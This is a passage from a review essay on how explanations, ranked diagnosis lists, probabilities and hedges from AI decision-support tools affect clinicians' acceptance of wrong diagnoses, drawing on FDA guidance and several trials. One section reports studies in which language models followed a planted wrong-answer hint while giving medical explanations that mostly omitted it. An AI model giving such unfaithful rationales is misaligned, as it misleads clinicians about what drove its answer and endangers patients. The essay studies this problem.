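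The FDA recommends that developers meet this last criterion by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. The output should include relevant details about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data, without overloading the reader. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a proper review. The agency also cites automation bias, which it says increases when people have to act quickly.

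A program that suggests several possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values could therefore qualify, but one that reads scans or is meant for the man with chest pain could not. The FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that uses ECG reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack.

Developers have always found the review criterion difficult, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), which calls the disclosure requirements in the previous (2022) guidance "virtually impossible to meet". The criterion also concerns what developers intend clinicians to be able to do. The FDA says that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it does not ask them to show that clinicians who review the basis of wrong advice then reject it. Experiments are needed to test whether clinicians do so.

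### The trial with 101 radiologists

The main clinical evidence for this view comes from the trial by Spitzer and colleagues. US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience made 2,020 diagnoses on 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from options, and the researchers counted only fully correct answers as correct.

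GPT-4 wrote the advice. The researchers asked it to diagnose the patient for the bare answer, and for the other two formats they asked it either to list and explain several diagnoses or to diagnose the patient and explain step by step. They did not correct any of its mistakes. They judged whether each explanation was correct separately from the diagnosis, and reported how often the radiologists accepted the model's diagnosis in each combination.

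| | No model | Bare answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Model's leading diagnosis correct | | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no model | | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Accepted a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Accepted a right diagnosis with a faulty explanation | | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
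| Accepted a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation | | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only step-by-step reasoning clearly made radiologists more accurate than they were without the model, by 12.2 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from a bare answer and a ranked list could both be due to chance. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare answer (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list (3.2 to 16.3).

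Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning helps physicians judge whether it is right, so they follow good advice and override bad advice. If they are right, the trial would be strong evidence against the claim that explanations mainly persuade physicians to agree with the model.

### Did reasoning reduce wrong acceptance?

The gain in accuracy is real, but the figures for wrong diagnoses do not support this interpretation. Radiologists accepted the wrong diagnosis in 28 of 92 decisions (30.4%) with step-by-step reasoning and in 34 of 120 (28%) with a bare answer. The bare-answer rate was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief explanation that came with the answer was correct. Reasoning did much better than a ranked list, but it did not reduce acceptance of wrong diagnoses compared with a bare answer.

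The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over lists also doesn't show that reasons help, because the model gave reasons for every entry in its lists. The lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step reasoning 189, so both groups had plenty of reasoning to read. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps that a list of named options discourages clinicians from thinking of others.

The answers meant to have no explanation averaged 63 words, and many included a short rationale. In an example from Spitzer and colleagues, a 59-year-old woman had a painful blind eye, a mass in the eye socket and masses in her liver. She had a melanoma that began in the eye. The answer gave the mass, her history and the liver findings as evidence of a cancer that had probably started in the eye. The trial therefore partly compares short explanations with long ones, and may understate the effect of adding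 reasons to an answer that has none.

Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed one more case in 20 correctly with the step-by-step prompt than with the bare prompt. Radiologists accepted right diagnoses about nine times in ten. If none of them would have solved that extra case on their own, GPT-4's right answer would add about 4.5 points to their average accuracy, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage. Some would probably have solved it anyway, so the true contribution is probably smaller.

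After the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct final diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with a bare answer. This is the best evidence that the wording itself mattered. But the two groups still faced partly different mistakes, and only four or five of them, so one unusually obvious or tempting mistake could considerably change how often either group accepted a wrong diagnosis.

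They also ran a separate analysis of the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with a list and 89.6% with a bare answer, compared with 77.6% without the model, and they found no significant effect of step-by-step reasoning. They point out that this analysis leaves out cases in which the model's help made the most difference. It is also very small, since the percentages fit a set of only eight cases. It probably contains few or no wrong diagnoses, because radiologists who saw lists usually accepted the model's mistakes and could hardly have scored 95.8% if there had been many. The result suggests that the format mattered little when the model was right, but it provides almost no evidence on whether format affects how often clinicians accept wrong diagnoses.

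Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the explanation was faulty and 90.8% when it was correct. If they were checking the reasoning, a faulty explanation should have made them more suspicious. These figures provide no evidence that errors in the reasoning led radiologists to reject a diagnosis. They do not prove that the radiologists skipped the reasoning, however, because the radiologists may have noticed the faults and rightly accepted the diagnosis anyway.

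The trial by Spitzer and colleagues also provides some evidence against the opposing view, that written reasoning makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong diagnoses. The step-by-step reasoning was about three times as long as the bare answer, but specialists accepted wrong diagnoses at almost the same rate with either. Khanna and colleagues, however, found that giving clinical reasons for wrong advice made medical students less accurate. Spitzer and colleagues had so few wrong cases that they could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

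### When checking takes less work than diagnosing

Written reasoning can help a clinician catch an error only if the clinician checks it, and a busy clinician may not do so if checking takes as long as diagnosing the patient again. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze, where finding a way out can take a long time, but if an AI marks its proposed route, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

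Fok and Weld collected published results for 29 tasks in which people received explanations from an AI. They judged that the explanations allowed people to verify the answer in five of these tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did equally well without the explanations. These results fit the theory but do not test it independently, since Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies had appeared. The only medical task involved treatment for sepsis, and its explanations neither allowed verification nor produced this kind of improvement. Step-by-step reasoning did not produce it in the radiology trial either, since GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists.

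*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this view more directly, using lay people. Across five experiments, 731 online workers had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a route that passed through a wall.

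On the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the route highlighted than when they saw only the AI's suggestion. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that checking a route saves little effort when people can easily solve the maze themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when the researchers raised the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents.

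The results for written explanations are more relevant to language models. When the researchers replaced the highlighted route with directions such as "left, up, right", people often accepted wrong exits, about as often as with no explanation. The directions contained everything needed to find the mistake, but people had to trace each word on the maze. In a small follow-up, the researchers made the error visible at a glance by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

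A clinician has to check a model's rationale against the patient's chart or scan, and some statements in the rationale take far more work to check than others.

| What a rationale might contain | How the doctor can check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Blood pressure is equal in both arms." | Compare it with the chart | The statement is plainly false |
| "The ECG shows the pattern of a blocked coronary artery." | Look at the ECG | The statement is true, but does not rule out a torn aorta |
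| "Narrowed arteries explain the lower pressure in the left arm." | Weigh this against other causes, and perhaps order a scan | The doctor has to diagnose the patient again |
| No mention of the difference between the arms | Reread the chart for missing findings | The doctor has to diagnose the patient again |

The view fits the first kind of error well but fits the others less well, including those in both invented rationales for the man with chest pain.

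Another of Fok and Weld's mazes shows why diagnosis is hard to check. Suppose someone must find which of three exits has the shortest route from the start. Marking one route proves that its exit can be reached, but not that the other routes are longer. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit from seeing the best route to each exit. Similarly, even if every finding fits a heart attack, the doctor still needs to know whether the findings fit a torn aorta better.

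A correct diagnosis can also come with faulty reasoning. In the case of the woman with the painful eye, one step of GPT-4's reasoning has the heading "Pathological Confirmation". The case description mentions that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis, but gives no laboratory result. A radiologist could spot this in seconds, but the model's diagnosis of melanoma was right. Fok and Weld warn that people may reject a correct answer because its explanation is wrong, and that even those who avoid this mistake still have to solve the problem themselves.

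How much work reasoning saves therefore depends on the setting. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, the reasoning was more than three times as long as the case description, so reading it hardly saved time, although a radiologist could quickly check a claim about a scan by looking at the image. A hospital record can run to hundreds of pages, so reasoning that points to a particular test result could save a clinician a long search, provided it doesn't leave out an important result.

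### Reasons that did not lead to the diagnosis

The view also assumes that the written reasons are the ones that led the model to its diagnosis. If they are not, a clinician can search them for the faulty step and never find it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

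In one experiment, each model answered a question and gave up to five reasons, each with a phrase quoted from the case. The researchers then hid the quoted phrases one at a time and asked the question again. Only about one in ten of these changes altered the answer. This suggests many of the stated reasons had little influence, but when reasons overlap, the remaining ones may be enough to support the same answer. If someone hid the age of the man with chest pain, a doctor would probably still suspect a heart attack from his pain and ECG, even if his age had contributed to the diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues accept that hiding one phrase at a time can underestimate how much the reasons matter.

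Supporters of this view also cite the finding that hiding phrases corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because each model began with only 8 to 14 wrong answers, so the correction rate depends on very few questions. Hiding phrases also slightly lowered average accuracy for all three models.

Their test with hints is more convincing. The researchers added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's explanations mentioned it in about half of cases, but Claude still chose the wrong option 80% of the time. A reader who saw only the explanation would usually find medical reasons for the answer and no mention of the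 hint.

Few clinicians would tell a model that a particular answer is correct, and the researchers say it is unsurprising that models trained to follow instructions comply with such an explicit hint. But a doctor might well type "I think this is a heart attack" before asking for a diagnosis. If this influenced the model in the same way, the doctor could mistake their own opinion, repeated back to them, for independent support. Afolabi and colleagues did not test this kind of suggestion, but they did test a subtler influence. They gave the models example questions in which the correct answer was always option B, and found that this had almost no effect.

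Clinicians cannot use unfaithful reasoning as a warning sign, either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, on 150 medical exam questions, several models' explanations were often less faithful for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Research on the problem in medicine is still at an early stage. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, calls faithfulness the clearest gap and says the work by Afolabi and colleagues comes closest to a solution.

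Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability when someone has a single decision to make. People often reach an answer quickly and work out their reasons afterwards, but others can still check those reasons. If a rationale includes the false claim that the man's blood pressure is equal in both arms, a doctor who looks at the chart will find the mistake, whether or not the model relied on that claim.

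This defence is limited because a doctor who finds a false reason has learned something useful, but finding only true reasons does not show that the model reached its diagnosis soundly. What actually influenced the diagnosis may not appear in the text. Spitzer and colleagues themselves acknowledge that unfaithful explanations are of little help in verifying a model's reasoning. The same problem affects the exemption in US law. The FDA says that clinicians will understand the basis of a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. A rationale that a language model composes to fit an answer cannot show them that, even if every statement in it is easy to check.

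## Whether ranked lists of diagnoses widen or narrow a clinician's thinking

A rationale supports only one diagnosis, even when every statement in it is true. A ranked list also gives alternatives, so its supporters see it as a remedy for premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before considering enough others. A doctor who sees the abnormal ECG of the man with the torn aorta may diagnose a heart attack and stop looking. If aortic dissection is fourth on the model's list, the doctor has a reason to reconsider the unequal blood pressures, even though the model's first answer is wrong.

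A trial from before language models supports this argument. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2015), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, asked 297 general practitioners to diagnose nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before gathering further information and was 6 percentage points more accurate than doctors without help (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). Another group gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of others they could not yet rule out. Their gain was smaller and could be due to chance (1.10, 0.88 to 1.37), but the two intervals overlap too much to conclude that early suggestions work better than late ones.

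Critics reply that a list can also narrow a doctor's thinking. Five plausible diagnoses look like the result of a thorough review, and a doctor who reads them may stop trying to think of a sixth. If the model has left out aortic dissection, for example, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

### How people read an incomplete list

The best-known evidence for this concern comes from a study of how people judge why a car won't start. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed participants a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes into branches. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw a version with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

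People who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The same researchers published the results again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980):

| Participants | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the cut tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
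| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first comparison, students should have added 39 percentage points to "other" but added only about 6. They gave most of the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people to what the tree left out, which seems slightly harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same cut tree, although the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

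Doctors make a similar error, giving the same possibilities more probability when more of them are named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (*Probability Judgment in Medicine*, 1995) described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen to 59 hospital doctors in training. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. On the longer list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list, but they received 69%. The probability given to gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the longer one.

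This result supports critics of lists, because doctors underrated whatever the list left out, but it also supports defenders, because doctors took alternatives more seriously once they were named. The wording also affected decisions. When Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with fever and headache, 20% recommended a brain scan if the text named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% did if it also named four more serious conditions. An extra scan could save the life of the man with chest pain, but it would find nothing in many other patients.

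Trusting a list is sometimes justified, however. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the car results. One was credibility, meaning that people may assume whoever drew the diagram included the main causes. A clinician can reasonably assume the same of a model whose lists usually contain the right diagnosis, but the assumption does harm when the list omits it.

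A list can also be narrower than it looks. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, all now old models, on 104 complex cases. On average, 2.4 to 2.7 of the diagnoses a model suggested for a case came from the same chapter of the International Classification of Diseases, but only 1.2 to 1.4 came from the chapter that contained the final diagnosis. The models often listed several similar diagnoses that were all wrong. For the man with chest pain, such a list might consist of heart attack, unstable angina and coronary artery spasm. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a cause was more important when the tree showed it as two branches, so three entries for coronary disease could make it seem more likely than one entry would.

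### First, lower or absent

Whether a list helps depends largely on where it ranks the right diagnosis. Suppose the model gives the doctor five possible diagnoses for the man with the torn aorta.

| Position of aortic dissection | How the doctor could go wrong | What researchers should measure |
|---|---|---|
| First | Keeping a different diagnosis or choosing a lower entry | How often clinicians who were wrong adopt the first entry |
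| Fourth, with heart attack first | Accepting heart attack | How often clinicians choose the right entry over the first one |
| Absent | Choosing any of the five entries | How often clinicians give a diagnosis that is not on the list, and how often those who were right keep theirs |

A single accuracy score does not show these differences. Many studies let clinicians write several possible diagnoses and count the answer as correct if any of them is right. A doctor who copied all five entries would get full marks in the first two situations, even if that doctor then treated the patient for a heart attack.

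Wrong acceptance is also harder to interpret in the third situation, where the list omits the right diagnosis. More clinicians will coincidentally match one of five wrong diagnoses on a list than a single wrong answer, so a comparison group without the list matters even more. In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, the acceptance rates for wrong first entries combine three cases in which the right diagnosis was lower on the list with four in which it was absent.

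### A list from a language model

The largest study of clinicians using a language model's lists supports the view that lists widen thinking. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google model trained for medical reasoning, with 20 US internal medicine specialists on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two doctors read each case, and each listed three to ten possible diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using internet search and medical references, and the other could also use AMIE.

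| | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis anywhere in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Doctors with AMIE were 7 percentage points more likely than those with search to have the right diagnosis somewhere on their list, but only 1 point more likely to put it first. AMIE's advantage over search was almost entirely in adding possibilities. These can be useful because a doctor may order a test for the third diagnosis on a list, but a doctor who has to treat the patient immediately usually acts on the first.

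Longer lists explain part of the gain, since each extra entry is another chance to include the correct diagnosis. The median list had six entries without help, seven with search and eight with AMIE. Specialists who knew the full case, but were not told who had written each list, rated the lists for appropriateness on a five-point scale. The average was 4.06 with AMIE and 3.80 with search, so the additions were not just padding.

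The study also recorded some harm. Doctors using AMIE added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, while those using search added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. These counts imply that doctors dropped about 12% of the right diagnoses they had started with when they used AMIE and about 11% when they used search, so there is no sign that AMIE made them abandon correct diagnoses more often than search did. However, the counts omit cases where a doctor moved the right diagnosis down the list, such as from first place to fifth, which is the change most like a harmful switch.

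AMIE's own lists had the right diagnosis first in 89 cases, lower down in 88 and nowhere in 125. The main results combine all three groups, so they do not show what doctors did in the 125 cases where the list could only mislead them. Writing their own lists first may also have protected the doctors, since McDuff and colleagues report that they tended to anchor on those lists. Chatting with the model instead of reading a fixed list may have protected them too. The suggested first question was for the ten most likely diagnoses "and why", so the study measured the combined effect of a list and its reasons.

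### When the right diagnosis is missing

Researchers in Japan directly studied what happens when the list omits the right diagnosis (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*). Their software questions patients on a tablet in the waiting room, writes up their history and suggests ten diagnoses. It is not a language model that a doctor consults. The researchers gave 22 physicians 16 of these histories from real patients, and half the physicians also saw the ten suggestions. The list included the right diagnosis in eight cases and omitted it in the other eight. Physicians had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses.

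Overall, physicians who saw the list were right in 57.4% of cases, almost the same as the 56.3% for those who didn't. Those who saw it did better than the others when it included the right diagnosis (84.1% correct versus 72.7%) and worse when it didn't (30.7% versus 38.6%). Both of these last differences could be due to chance in a study of this size, but they are in the direction that the two arguments predict.

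A second paper from the same trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, examined every diagnosis the physicians wrote. Physicians who saw the software's list wrote 490 diagnoses, and those who did not wrote 485. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, 56.1% of the diagnoses written by physicians who saw it matched one of its entries, compared with 39.9% in the other group, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

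In these cases, only a diagnosis that the software had not suggested could be correct. Physicians without the list wrote 149 such diagnoses, and physicians with it wrote 107. This is the clearest evidence that a list can narrow clinicians' thinking, although the researchers chose this analysis after the trial and the loss of accuracy itself was uncertain. The limit of three diagnoses probably contributed to the narrowing. McDuff and colleagues allowed up to ten, so doctors could add the model's suggestions without removing their own.

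Whether this software's list helps on average depends on how often it contains the right diagnosis. If the gain of 11.4 points and the loss of 7.9 points were exact, the list would need to contain it in more than about 41% of cases, but the trial was too small to establish those figures precisely.

### Asking doctors whether to trust the list

An obvious safeguard is to make clinicians consider whether the list might be wrong. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested this at Dokkyo Medical University with the same kind of software, in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. Twenty physicians read 20 histories, each with ten suggested diagnoses, and wrote one to three of their own within three minutes. Half the lists lacked the right diagnosis. This is close to the software's actual performance, as it had listed the final diagnosis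 for only 172 of the 381 patients from whom the researchers drew the cases.

For every case, half the physicians also had to say whether they thought the list contained the right diagnosis. They correctly said yes in 87 of the 100 judgements where it did, but recognised that the diagnosis was missing in only 36 of the 100 where it didn't. They therefore answered "yes" 151 times out of 200, although the list contained the right diagnosis only 100 times. Physicians could tell complete lists from incomplete ones to some extent, but they mostly assumed that the answer was there.

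Answering the question did not improve the physicians' diagnoses. Those who had to answer it were right in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. Answering it may even have increased their trust in the software. At the end, those who had answered it estimated the software's accuracy at 72.5% on average, compared with 45% for the others, though with ten physicians in each group this difference could also be due to chance.

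Sakamoto and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had correctly judged whether the list contained the right diagnosis, and 20.8% when they had misjudged it. They suggest that judging the list better could improve diagnosis, but the causation could easily run the other way. A physician who recognises a heart attack from the history will write it down, and will also see at once whether it is on the list. Because everyone in the study saw the suggestions, it measures the effect of asking physicians to judge the list, not the effect of the list itself.

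### How long a list should be

A longer list is less likely to omit the right diagnosis but can make it harder to find among the wrong ones. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports that the full lists from leading older programs contained the right diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, but experts considered only 19% to 37% of the entries reasonable. When researchers counted only the top five or ten entries, the right diagnosis appeared in about 35% to 45% of cases.

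A shorter list is sometimes better. In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors* (2016), 26 clinicians diagnosed eight difficult cases before and after using a decision support program. The share of cases in which they missed the right diagnosis, or even its category, fell from 28% to 15%. When their first list included the right diagnosis, their lists became shorter, so the program also helped them rule out other diagnoses. The study had no group that reconsidered the cases without the program, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

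### What percentages add

Some systems show a probability beside each diagnosis. Much of the clinical evidence on these displays comes from image classifiers for skin disease, which choose among a fixed set of conditions. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of showing a classifier's output to clinicians, including a probability for every diagnosis and similar images. Probabilities worked better than similar images when clinicians used the system on mobile devices, but faulty output misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

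A newer classifier produced a similar benefit. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians assessed images of skin lesions with and without the classifier's probabilities for seven possible diagnoses. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with the probabilities, about the same as the classifier's own 81%. Because the study compared this help only with no help, it does not show whether the probabilities were more useful than a ranked list of diagnoses without them.

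Clinicians can also misread the percentages. Classifiers of this kind usually rescale their scores so that the probabilities for the available options add up to 100%. If a patient has an eighth condition that the classifier does not cover, it still divides the full 100% among the other seven. The percentages therefore show how likely each option is compared with the others, but not how likely it is to be right. To estimate that, the reader has to multiply the option's percentage by the chance that the list contains the right diagnosis.

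Suppose a model prints weights for the man with chest pain, and its lists contain the right diagnosis in 80% of similar cases:

| Diagnosis | Printed weight | Chance after allowing for a missing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acute heart attack | 60% | 48% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 20% | 16% |
| Pericarditis | 10% | 8% |
| Aortic dissection | 6% | 5% |
| Oesophageal spasm | 4% | 3% |
| Something not on the list | Not shown | 20% |

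The second most likely possibility is that the correct diagnosis is not on the list, but the printed figures don't show this. A language model can add "something else: 20%", but it doesn't have to, and its figures may be inaccurate either way. The fault-tree experiments suggest that few readers would account for the missing 20% themselves.

Even accurate percentages could lead a clinician to dismiss a dangerous condition. A doctor might ignore aortic dissection because it is listed at 6%, although even a 5% chance of it can justify an urgent scan. With a list without percentages, the doctor has to decide how seriously to take a lower-ranked diagnosis.

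The experiment by Khanna and colleagues provides weak evidence that showing probabilities can reduce the effect of wrong advice. When the advice was wrong and came without an explanation, students kept more of their points on the right diagnosis if they saw probabilities than if they saw a single diagnosis. But those students also saw a list of alternatives, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the list. The right diagnosis was also always one of the five options, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing.

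None of these studies compared the same list with and without percentages, or varied only the list's length. A direct test of the percentages would give three groups of clinicians the same five diagnoses in the same order. One group would see no percentages, one would see percentages that add up to 100% across the five, and one would see percentages that leave a share for "none of these". The test would need enough cases in which the right diagnosis is missing from the list, because the third version should help most in those cases.

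## The view that stated uncertainty makes clinicians more careful

A percentage on a ranked list shows how strongly a model favours one diagnosis over the others. A model can also express doubt about its answer as a whole, as in the hedged sentence from the invented case, "This is possibly an acute heart attack, but I'm not sure." Supporters of stated uncertainty expect these signals to help clinicians accept fewer wrong diagnoses by showing them where to spend effort. A doctor in a crowded emergency department can't work through every case twice, but if the model expresses doubt about three patients out of 20, the doctor can go back to those three and may find the unequal blood pressures of the man with the torn aorta.

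On this view, a hedge can also prompt a doctor to recheck a diagnosis when the written rationale contains no false statements and gives the doctor nothing obvious to dispute. UC Irvine (2025) reported that uncertainty phrasing can help general users judge how accurate a language model's answers are.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about medical images, goes further, arguing that an advisory model should give a recommendation only when its confidence is high, because clinicians have to verify every suggestion and a confident mistake may bias them. Clinicians would then see fewer suggestions, most of them right, but would get no help with many of the hardest cases. Both proposals also need a model that is less confident when it is wrong, which is not true of every model. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*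 (2026), the model's confidence was not associated with better diagnostic accuracy.

Clinicians should at least recognise hedges, since they write many themselves. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 62,811 sections of notes from University of California outpatient clinics. They compared the notes that AI systems had drafted from conversations with patients with the versions that clinicians signed. Where clinicians reworded a sentence, they removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. They replaced "likely" more often than any other hedge, changing it to "possibly".

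Those counts overstate how cautious the clinicians were. Their rewording was about 43% longer than the text it replaced, so the number of hedges per word hardly rose, and the researchers counted "or" and "if" as hedges. Clinicians' familiarity with hedging may not make them much more careful either. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. A doctor who hedges for that reason may take a model's hedge as a routine precaution rather than a sign that the patient needs another look.

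### Forms of stated uncertainty

Developers can show doubt in several ways, and each gives the doctor different information.

| Form | What the doctor might see | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Acute heart attack (confidence 60%)" | How much doubt, but not about what |
| Label | "Low confidence" | Which side of a cut-off the answer falls on |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems like a heart attack" | The model may be unable to answer |
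| Impersonal hedge | "It's not clear, but it seems like a heart attack" | The case itself may be difficult |
| Figure for each step | "Narrowed arteries explain the lower pressure in the left arm (70% uncertain)" | Which inference to check |
| Highlighted words | "Heart attack" shaded red | Which words had low probability when the model wrote them |
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" | Nothing about this patient |

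A disclaimer under every answer may make people warier in general, but it can't direct their attention to the wrong answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which disclaimers about a language model's limitations reduced excessive trust. It also points out that people often accept wrong answers even though all the major platforms display warnings.

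Small changes in wording can have large effects on reliance. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often lay people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The figure was 68% after "I would answer it's", which mentions no degree of confidence, so "pretty sure" may have worked as a mild hedge even though it sounds like reassurance. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests as few as 25 responses to each phrase. The order of similar phrases may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be.

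In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee studied 156 people playing Codenames, a word-guessing game, with simulated help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better play than low or high uncertainty, regardless of how accurate the help was. This is some evidence against the idea that stated uncertainty works by showing people where to look, because if the same wording worked best with accurate and inaccurate help, much of its benefit may have come from its tone. A bad guess in Codenames also does little harm, so the level of uncertainty that worked best there may not suit a diagnosis.

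### First-person and impersonal hedges

The most informative experiment on hedges used medical questions, but its participants were lay people. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) analysed responses from 404 US online workers, after excluding 252 who failed quality checks. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use any source, including the internet. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant in July 2023. Four of those answers were wrong.

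One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, the researchers picked half the answers at random and replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The rest of each answer stayed the same. One of the two groups saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

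People gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time when it didn't hedge, 77.6% when it used impersonal hedges and 74.8% when it used first-person hedges. Their accuracy was 63.9%, 67.9% and 72.8% respectively. Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference, and people who saw them were still slightly less accurate than people who had no AI, whose accuracy was 74.2%.

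Kim and colleagues then analysed right and wrong AI answers separately. When the AI is wrong on a yes-or-no question, anyone who also gets it wrong has given the AI's answer, so people's accuracy on those questions shows how often they accepted the AI's mistakes.

| | Matched the AI's right answers | Matched the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
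| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

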